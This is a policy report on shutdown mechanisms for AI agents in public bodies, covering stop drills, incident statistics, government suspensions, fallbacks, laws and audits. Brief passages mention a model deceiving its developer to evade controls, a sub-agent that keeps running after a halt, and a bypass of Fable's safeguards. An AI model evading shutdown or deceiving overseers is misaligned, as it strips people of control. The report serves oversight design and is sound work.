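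UK AISI also describes a joint exercise in which several countries tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It notes that earlier exercises showed how much small changes in method can affect results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar evaluation by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, which tested whether agents leak data when users make harmless requests.

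A public body could publish useful drill results without helping an attacker. For each drill, it could give the date, the number of agents, how long they took to stop, how many actions they took after the order, and whether the fallback worked. It could keep the details of any weakness private until it had fixed the problem.

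## Who may order a stop, and what has stopped public systems so far?

A drill can show that a stop works once somebody orders it, but Perez found that in most recorded cases of harm from AI, nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. The finding comes from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on 1,400 incidents. Each model separately answered the same questions about what had stopped each system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez settled their disagreements by fixed rules or by judging the case himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

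In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop was usually a decision by an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cut it off | 34 | 14% |
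| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 | 13% |

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system in 340 but didn't. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of these, although the proportion varied greatly with the type of harm and the type of system:

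| Type of incident | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that isn't an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a person | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Authority was usually missing in incidents of economic harm, and technology was usually missing in incidents involving agents. An agent that paid benefits to the wrong people would fit both patterns. The data can't show which matters more, because only 35 of the incidents in the table involve agents, and the 30 with missing technology include 15 vehicles and 8 robots but just 6 software agents.

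The 80% figure measures how rarely anyone interrupted a reported harm, not how often stop mechanisms fail. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is rarely reported. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016, and the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

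The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%, so the feasibility coding is less reliable. Perez also re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one rule Perez gave the models, which was to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as missing technology instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. That assumption is extreme, because a platform can often delete a deepfake once it knows about it. Perez's own check recodes only the disputed cases that the rule settled, and gives 68%. Deepfakes also have little to do with how an agency runs its own services.

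The 340 unused stops may be more relevant to a public body, because they show that having the means to stop a system doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Aviation has the same problem. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

### Public systems that people challenged

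Several governments have run automated systems that people tried to stop. The ones described here calculated debts or scored people. They were not AI agents, because they didn't plan tasks or use tools, but they show how long a harmful system can keep running when the people who object to it have no power to stop it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earns 13,000 in the first six months, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging treats her as having earned 500 every fortnight, even when she had no income, so the system may calculate a debt she doesn't owe.

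Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a pilot in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of APRA, Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. The government did not stop using income averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, almost three years later. AAP reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019.

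The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers raised concerns about the scheme, and that ministers dismissed or ignored them for almost five years. That statement comes from the ministers' political opponents, who had since taken office, but the dates alone show that public criticism didn't stop the scheme promptly.

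The ministers and senior officials who could have ended Robodebt belonged to the government that was collecting the money. A court could also intervene, but only if somebody brought a case. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court set aside Deanna Amato's debt, after the government had already stopped raising debts by income averaging alone. Perez counts Robodebt among the court-ordered stops, although by his own account the government acted first. The threat of losing in court may still have persuaded it to act.

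If the scheme had run under a charter that expired every 90 days, officials would have had to renew it about 18 times, including 11 times after the heavy criticism began. They might have signed every renewal, but somebody would have had to put their name to each decision to continue, which is harder than leaving a system running.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud, including benefit fraud. Legislation gave it a specific legal basis in 2014. The authorities had no duty to tell people they had been flagged, so someone wrongly flagged might never find out. Civil-society organisations sued the state in 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked.

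Challenges can also fail. American courts have used COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica documented racial disparities in the scores. The same year Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing, with cautions about its limits. Perez records no stop of COMPAS and says that no institution had a structure for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. By contrast, a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

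### When a government stopped a supplier

In June 2026 a US government order cut off two AI models within days of their release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

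Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew Fable and Mythos from everyone, while its other models stayed available.

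Access returned in stages. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), about 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos back first. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable began returning to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic still had to restore access there.

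A public body that depended on Fable would have lost its agent on a Friday evening. A contract couldn't have prevented this, because the supplier had to obey the order. A body outside the United States would have been in an even weaker position, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals and the first organisations to regain access were American.

Fable had been public for only three days, so few agencies would have chosen to depend on it. An agency was more likely to depend on it by accident, if its software switched to the newest model automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check model names, aliases, and the rules for where their software sends requests. The change-control clause in the invented charter would have prevented such a switch, because a new model suspends the charter until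 the head of payments signs again.

Automatic fallback to another model creates a similar risk because it keeps the agent running, possibly on a model that nobody has tested for the task. The invented agency could name a second model in its charter, run it through the same drills and allow a switch only to that model. In June, an older Anthropic model would have been enough. A model from another company would also protect the agency if an order covered everything the first supplier offered, though both models might still run in the same cloud.

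Anthropic also changed Fable before it returned, adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests, to block the bypass. Requests similar to the bypass now went to a weaker model, and the company admitted that the classifier might flag harmless requests more often. An agency that resumed work on 1 July without new tests would have assumed that the restored model behaved like the old one.

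Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The directive has not been published, and its legal basis has not been stated. A public body can avoid similar confusion over its own agent by deciding beforehand who may stop it, what evidence they need, and who may object or restart it.

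### Any employee, or only trained staff?

Giving everyone the power to stop a machine makes it more likely that somebody will act in time. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules let everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including drivers, guards and gatekeepers, signal danger, and required them to carry detonators on duty. The drawback is misuse. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

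Chemical plants let only qualified operators order a shutdown, because a shutdown done in the wrong sequence can cause an accident. In the United States, other workers may refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but a refusal doesn't stop the plant.

California's refinery rule combines the two approaches. It lets any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown when there is a process safety hazard, but leaves the order to the qualified operator in charge. Employers have had to guarantee both powers since October 2017.

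| Arrangement | Suits a system where | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may stop it | The danger is visible and stopping is usually safe | Needless or malicious stops |
| Only trained staff may stop it | A badly ordered shutdown is dangerous | The person who sees the danger may have no power |
| Anyone may recommend a stop and a trained person decides | Those who notice danger may not know how to stop safely | Delay, or a wrong refusal |

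The invented benefits agency could let every employee, including call-centre staff, freeze refunds that haven't gone out, rather than only recommend a stop. A freeze does little harm, while cancelling the agent's access can leave a payment's status uncertain. A stop-holder would then have 30 minutes to lift the freeze or halt the agent completely, and the freeze would continue until somebody decided.

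The agent issues at most 12 refunds an hour, so a mistaken freeze of half an hour would delay about six. Misuse is also easier to deal with than on a train, because the software can log who froze the payments. The agency would need to promise not to punish honest mistakes, or employees might not press the button.

### How much evidence is enough?

Chemical plants set the conditions for a shutdown in advance, so nobody has to argue about them while pressure is rising. Perez finds that AI rules more often leave the organisation running a system to judge whether it has become dangerous. An agency has reason to be lenient when a stop would mean a backlog or an embarrassing announcement. In the invented agency, the head of payments can order a stop but is also responsible for getting refunds out, so at least one person without that responsibility should be able to order one too. The agency could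 give this power to its legal adviser.

Warnings about a public service also tend to arrive separately. A single claimant who disputes a debt looks like an ordinary complaint, and staff may notice a pattern only if somebody counts. The invented agency could use three kinds of trigger:

- **Automatic:** the software halts the agent if an award falls because of its action, or if the payment ledger shows a refund with no matching log entry.
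- **Counted:** a stop-holder must halt refunds if three claimants in a week report wrong amounts and officers confirm them, or if a weekly sample of 100 refunds contains more than two errors.
- **Unanswered warning:** if an employee, adviser or lawyer gives written reasons to think the agent is acting unlawfully, the head of payments must reply with reasons within five working days. The agent pauses if she doesn't.

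The last trigger adapts Perez's proposal that credible evidence from an organisation using a high-risk AI system should oblige the regulator to give a reasoned decision within a fixed time. With this trigger, ministers determined to continue Robodebt could still have written a bad answer to each warning, but they couldn't have kept the scheme running by ignoring the warnings.

An authority doesn't need to know the cause of a problem before ordering a stop. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. The other major regulators had already done so, including China's two days earlier and Europe's one day earlier.

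### What can an overseer do?

Some triggers still need a person to notice something and act, and there is good reason to doubt that people do this well. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. According to Perez, Green concludes that these policies make the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a human check that people can't perform.

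People tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and they sometimes override its correct decisions. Their attention also fades when a process rarely needs them. An overseer can then take the blame for a system she could not really control. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price call such a person a "liability sponge".

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by three legal scholars, offers a partial answer to this problem. It agrees that adding a person can produce a system with the weaknesses of both human and machine, but argues that policymakers should first specify what the person is for and then design the rest of the system around that role. An overseer might correct errors, take over when the system fails, explain decisions, or ensure that an affected person deals with a human being. These roles require different skills and amounts of time.

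Their argument is plausible, but a clear job description doesn't by itself make anyone more attentive. If the invented agency asked the duty manager to approve 111 refunds a day, she might soon approve them without looking, even if the charter described her role precisely. She has a better chance of staying attentive with a narrower task. When an alarm sounds, she gets the last ten refunds and the claimants' records, and has ten minutes to decide whether to halt the agent.

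Perez points out that a machine can also stop itself and then call someone. The duty manager then only has to decide whether it is safe to continue. Green's criticism would still apply if the manager routinely restarted the agent without investigating.

### The cost of a needless stop

The right threshold for stopping depends on what a mistaken stop would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that an hour's stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of that hour if it isn't. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

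*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The invented agent issues up to 12 refunds an hour, averaging 90 each, so it could wrongly pay out about 1,080 in an hour. Suppose a needless stop costs the agency 120 an hour in staff time and delay. The threshold for stopping is then 120 / (120 + 1,080), or 10%. The duty manager should halt the refunds if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the alarm is real, even if it is probably false.

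The answer changes if the same agent makes emergency payments to people with no money for food. If the agency values the hardship from a needless hour's delay at 1,080, the threshold rises to 50%. The agency would then do better to refer emergency payments to officers immediately than to stop them. Hardship is difficult to value, but an agency that never considers it is likely to assume that a stop does no harm.

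A stop can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs disappeared along the Gulf Coast and deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The effects of the suspension are hard to separate from those of the disaster.

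A public body whose agents all use the same model faces a similar choice when one of them goes wrong. If the model may be the cause, it makes sense to halt them all at first. But the public body should review each agent within a day or so and restart those that don't share the fault.

### Who may object, and who may restart?

A payments manager with a growing backlog, a claimant waiting for money or the agent's supplier may object to a stop. The agent should stay halted while somebody considers the objection, since otherwise anyone could defeat an emergency stop by objecting. A bill pending in the US Congress takes the same approach to shutdown orders issued by the government. In the invented agency, the chief executive's office could decide on objections because it neither ordered the stop nor runs the refunds, and it could do so within one working day.

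Perez proposes that a government's emergency order to halt an AI system state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. This would protect companies and their customers from an order that nobody revisits. Automatic expiry would be a poor rule for an agency's own stop button, because the agent could restart before anyone had found the fault. The agency can instead set a date to review the stop and keep the agent halted until somebody approves a restart.

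Restarting should require more evidence than stopping. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, then kept it grounded for 20 months without setting a date for its return. When the FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, it listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly.

The invented charter could set these conditions for a restart:

1. Staff have found the cause, or removed the permission that allowed the harm.
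2. The repaired agent has passed a drill based on the original fault.
3. Officers have corrected the affected records and listed the claimants who still need help.
4. The head of payments and one person outside the payments team have both signed.
5. The agent restarts with a low daily limit, which rises only after officers have checked a sample of its work.

The outside signature matters because the head of payments has the strongest reason to clear the backlog. If nobody can find the cause, the agency can still restart the agent with narrower permissions under the first condition.

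### A workable fallback

Perez argues that essential services should have to maintain a defined minimum during an AI interruption, rather than their normal level. This makes a fallback affordable, because the invented agency doesn't need enough officers to do all of the agent's work. It still has to decide which people can't wait.

Suppose each of the agency's six officers can pay ten refunds a day. In an outage as long as Fable's, which lasted 19 days and included 12 working days, they would pay 720. The agent, which also works weekends, would have paid about 2,100. The last claimants would get their money about 12 days late, which is tolerable for most people owed a small refund. If 300 of the 6,000 claimants were in urgent need, the officers could pay them all within the first five days, but only if the agency already had a way to identify them.

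Address corrections are more urgent than they look, because an appointment letter or a cheque sent to an old address can cause new problems. Officers could start with claimants who are due a letter that week. The agency should also tell people about the delay, or they may call repeatedly and take up the time of staff who are trying to help them.

The invented agency's first drill showed that the officers need their own copy of the list of claimants, which the agent shouldn't be able to change. They also need regular practice. Six officers working for 12 days would take 72 days of labour from other work, so the plan has to specify which work will wait. A one-hour drill won't show whether the agency can sustain this for almost three weeks.

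The fallback must also work without the supplier that has failed. If the officers find records or draft letters with an AI assistant that runs on the same model as the agent, they could lose both at once. An ordinary payment program would avoid this problem and work faster than six officers, but it would repeat any error in the list. If the list may be wrong, officers have to check each claimant's original file before paying.

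## What do laws, standards and auditors require?

The invented agency tests its shutdown mechanism because its own charter requires it, and few outside rules would. A rule can require that a shutdown mechanism exists, that somebody tests it, or that someone independent checks it. Most AI rules require none of these, and the binding ones usually require at most that the mechanism exists.

The rules also bind different parties. The deployer and the developer control different parts of an agent, so a rule that binds only one of them doesn't cover the whole agent.

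### Seven of forty

Perez surveyed forty documents whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement. His count includes public powers to order a halt, private duties to carry one out, and requirements to build in the ability to halt.

The seven are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean acts, two Chinese measures on AI services, and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act apply to the running system itself. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. Under the California act, which concerns labels, if a customer changes a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours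 of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one gives seven of 28, or a quarter. Several others, such as company policies, cannot be legally binding. The survey also leaves out general legal powers, including the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June. It shows that there is little AI-specific law on stopping systems, but governments may have other ways to do so.

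Perez reproduces halting provisions from the seven, and none of those provisions requires anyone to test the stop. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

### Duties on public bodies that use agents

| Instrument | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Must an outsider check it? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) | Yes, for high-risk systems | General testing only | Usually not for benefits systems | Applies to benefits systems from December 2027 |
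| US memorandum M-25-21 | A fail-safe, for high-impact AI | General testing before use | No, the review is internal | Issued April 2025 |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Recommended | No duty | No duty | Voluntary, published January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Guidance only | No specific duty | Certification covers the management system | Voluntary, published 2023 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No duty | No duty | No duty | Voluntary, updated May 2026 |

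Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest in this group to legally requiring a stop button. The provider of a high-risk system must supply it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", and the staff whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able to use that control. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing or reclaiming them. An agent that could cut benefits would probably count as high-risk, but the status of one that only returns overpaid money is less clear.

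The EU AI Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. For benefits systems, the provider generally assesses its own compliance. High-risk systems need general testing, which might include the stop button, but Article 14(4)(e) doesn't require anyone to test the button or retest it after an update.

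Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may still create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions and that the deployer gets no independent means of finding risks the instructions don't cover. An agency would probably have to suspend an agent that wrongly cut awards, but repeatedly overpaying refunds by 20 might not count as a risk under the article.

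A public body can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that turned a general office assistant into a benefits agent could therefore be required to build in a way to stop it, even though another company still ran the model. The original provider would have to give the agency information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act this help is meant for proving compliance, not for stopping the system.

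The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed both articles. They now apply to listed uses such as benefits from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028. According to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 became applicable on 2 August 2026 and let national authorities require corrections to high-risk systems, or restrict and recall them. Authorities can use these powers to take a system out of service, but no authority can order anyone to press the Article 14 button.

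When something goes wrong, the Act mostly sets the order in which people must notify each other. It doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. The hypothetical agency could have suspended its agent, sent every notice on time and believed it had met these duties while the sub-agent with the unlisted password kept opening files.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies that use AI for "high-impact" purposes to test the system before deployment, monitor it, arrange human oversight and have a suitable fail-safe. An agency must discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices, but it could meet the testing requirement by measuring how accurately an agent sorts claims, without ever trying to halt it.

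The voluntary framework from the US standards institute, NIST, is more direct. Under its item MANAGE 2.4, mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system should be "in place and applied". NIST's October 2026 tenets cover agent identity. Identifying an agent can help staff find the right credential to cancel, but it doesn't show that cancelling the credential works.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to Perez, the standard's advice on having a rollback plan and turning features off is guidance only. An organisation can pay an outside body to certify it against the standard, but the certificate covers how it manages AI in general, so a council that asks a supplier for one should also ask for the date and result of the last shutdown test.

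Singapore had no binding AI statute in July 2026, and its framework for agentic AI is voluntary. A public body anywhere can make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract. The contract works best if it copies a specific item, such as MANAGE 2.4, and adds a deadline and a test, because a promise to "follow the framework" gives a court or auditor little to check.

### Duties on developers

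The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill wouldn't cover the invented agency, because it doesn't sell AI, but it might cover the agency's supplier.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would set these duties by rule and would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version.

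The bill does not require anyone to test any of this. The department would publish only voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Even if a developer's shutdown control has been broken for two years, the 30 days begin only when the company finds out, so a company that never tests the control could avoid a penalty for longer than one that tests it every month. A duty to test would remove this advantage.

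An outside check would come only after an emergency. The Secretary could order a halt after a "covered incident", such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying it.

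The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that occur outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model. Perez adds that neither this bill nor California's vetoed 2024 shutdown bill specifies the order for applying its measures.

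Other American measures are less detailed, and most are less advanced:

| Measure | Stop | Test or outside check | Latest status found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Required | No test duty; verification after an emergency order | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Required | None in its sponsor's summary | Senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
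| Stop Rogue AI Act | Guidelines on controlling agents | None in the published summary | Announced on 9 September, not yet introduced a week later |
| California's order | Sought | Independent verification sought | Issued in September 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Not mentioned | Outside auditor or evaluator recommended | Signed on 29 September, voluntary |

The AI Kill Switch Act has gained support since July, when it had one cosponsor. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed at least eleven by 5 October, including two Republicans. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, has since been elected to the House Democratic leadership and wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

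Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide when to use it. In September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that such a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. His objection blocked unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill.

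The Stop Rogue AI Act would do more for deployers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. In the invented drill, an agency with good records of this kind would have found the unlisted password sooner. But tracking an agent doesn't shut it down, and guidelines would leave the agency to decide whether to test the shutdown.

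California's September order comes closest to requiring both a shutoff and proof that it works. It seeks shutoffs whose effectiveness has been independently verified, but does not require them. The state's existing law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Perez observes that neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to halt the model.

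The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power doesn't include a test of how quickly the provider could withdraw the model.

Companies' own policies have much the same gap. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding development or release, but Perez finds nothing in them about halting a running model. Microsoft goes somewhat further in its 2022 standard, which asks teams to document how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. An agency could usefully ask any supplier how long that shutoff takes.

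### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, a service provider or a user, so a deployer could receive one. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

This power is broad, but few situations trigger it. If an agency's agent paid the wrong people, for example, the harm would be financial, which doesn't qualify. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to run it. The minister responsible for technology may recommend that companies prepare for an emergency shutdown, but nobody has to build or test one.

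Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill this gap. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. A company that had broken no rule could keep running a faulty system while officials looked for a violation.

Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help fix it. Government agencies can require a temporary suspension when necessary, whether or not the company has failed to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined.

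The Vietnamese law has been in force since March 2026. Existing systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can suspend an existing system if it judges that the system is likely to cause serious harm. Outside this transition, officials can suspend a system only after a serious incident.

The Vietnamese law would be more useful to the invented agency because its trigger isn't limited to physical danger. The Korean law lets officials act before harm occurs, which matters more for an agent that controls equipment. Neither law requires a drill, so officials in both countries could order a stop without knowing whether it would work.

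### What can an auditor examine?

An agency can't fill these gaps by reading what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined public information on 30 deployed agents and found no results of internal safety tests for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but an agency can't tell. It can put a right to see test evidence in its contract, then have an auditor check that evidence along with the agency's own records.

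Suppose an auditor visits the invented agency six months after its failed first drill:

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Finds the version in force on the day of the drill | The drill covered fewer tools than the agent now has |
| Access records | Compares every working credential with the list of registered agents | A sub-agent has a password that nobody listed |
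| Drill logs | Recalculates the time to stop from the payment, records and token systems | The dashboard turned green before the sub-agent stopped |
| Repairs | Traces each fault to a dated change and the person who made it | Staff wrote "fixed" but the noon job is still scheduled |
| Retests | Checks that a later drill recreated the original conditions | The retest had no sub-agent running |

The auditor should compare every credential with the register instead of taking a sample. If the agency has 40 credentials and one is unlisted, a random sample of ten has only a 25% chance of including it. Software can check all 40 in seconds.

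Auditors distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it has worked over a period. A diagram showing that the stop button cancels every token is evidence of design, while evidence of operation would include the records of every drill and nightly trial over the six months, including failed ones. A perfect record might mean that the stop is reliable, or that staff delete failed trials and rerun them, so the auditor needs the system's original log as well as the summary.

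Each fault found in the first drill needs its own record of discovery, repair and retest. Busy staff are most likely to skip the retest. If they replaced the password but never repeated the drill with a sub-agent working, the auditor should mark the fault as open.

The auditor can choose the time of one more drill and watch it. Such a drill is harder to rehearse for than an announced inspection, and it lets the auditor see the fallback, which leaves few traces in the logs. The auditor shouldn't report to the head of payments, who signed the charter and wants the refunds to continue.

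Perez notes that deployers can't inspect a model and that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate one, so both rely largely on what the developer tells them. An auditor can establish that a cancelled token no longer works in the payment system, but needs a joint test or evidence from the developer's auditor to establish whether the developer could block the agency's account within ten minutes.

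### The beginnings of an audit law

The main federal proposal on audits is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. The audits would also cover how companies respond to the risks they detect, which could include shutting a system down, but the published summaries don't mention testing the shutdown. The bill would separately let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

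As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep more protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new text had still not been published a week later. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also let states go further. Which version Congress chooses therefore matters to a state that wants verified shutoffs.

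California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and set standards for their conduct. This could help a council identify a qualified auditor. But a registered auditor could still examine a system for bias without checking how to shut it down.

These measures also focus mainly on developers or auditors. A benefits agency could buy a model that had passed every audit and connect it to a payment system that still accepts cancelled tokens. Financial regulators already require investment firms to test the kill function of their trading systems every year, even though the firms often buy some of the software. A similar rule would require public bodies to test shutdown in the systems where the agent's actions take effect.

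### Should testing be mandatory?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law now guarantees that a developer can shut down its most powerful systems. One supporter, quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to win customers from those who can't. The market might reward good shutdown controls without a mandate if buyers could see which ones worked, but the Agent Index suggests that they usually can't. Claimants have even less influence than buyers because they don't choose the agency's supplier.

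An agency can also easily meet a requirement to have a shutdown mechanism without showing that the mechanism works. The hypothetical agency would have met such a requirement before its first drill. This is the best argument for mandatory tests, because the people responsible for a system may prefer not to look for its hidden faults.

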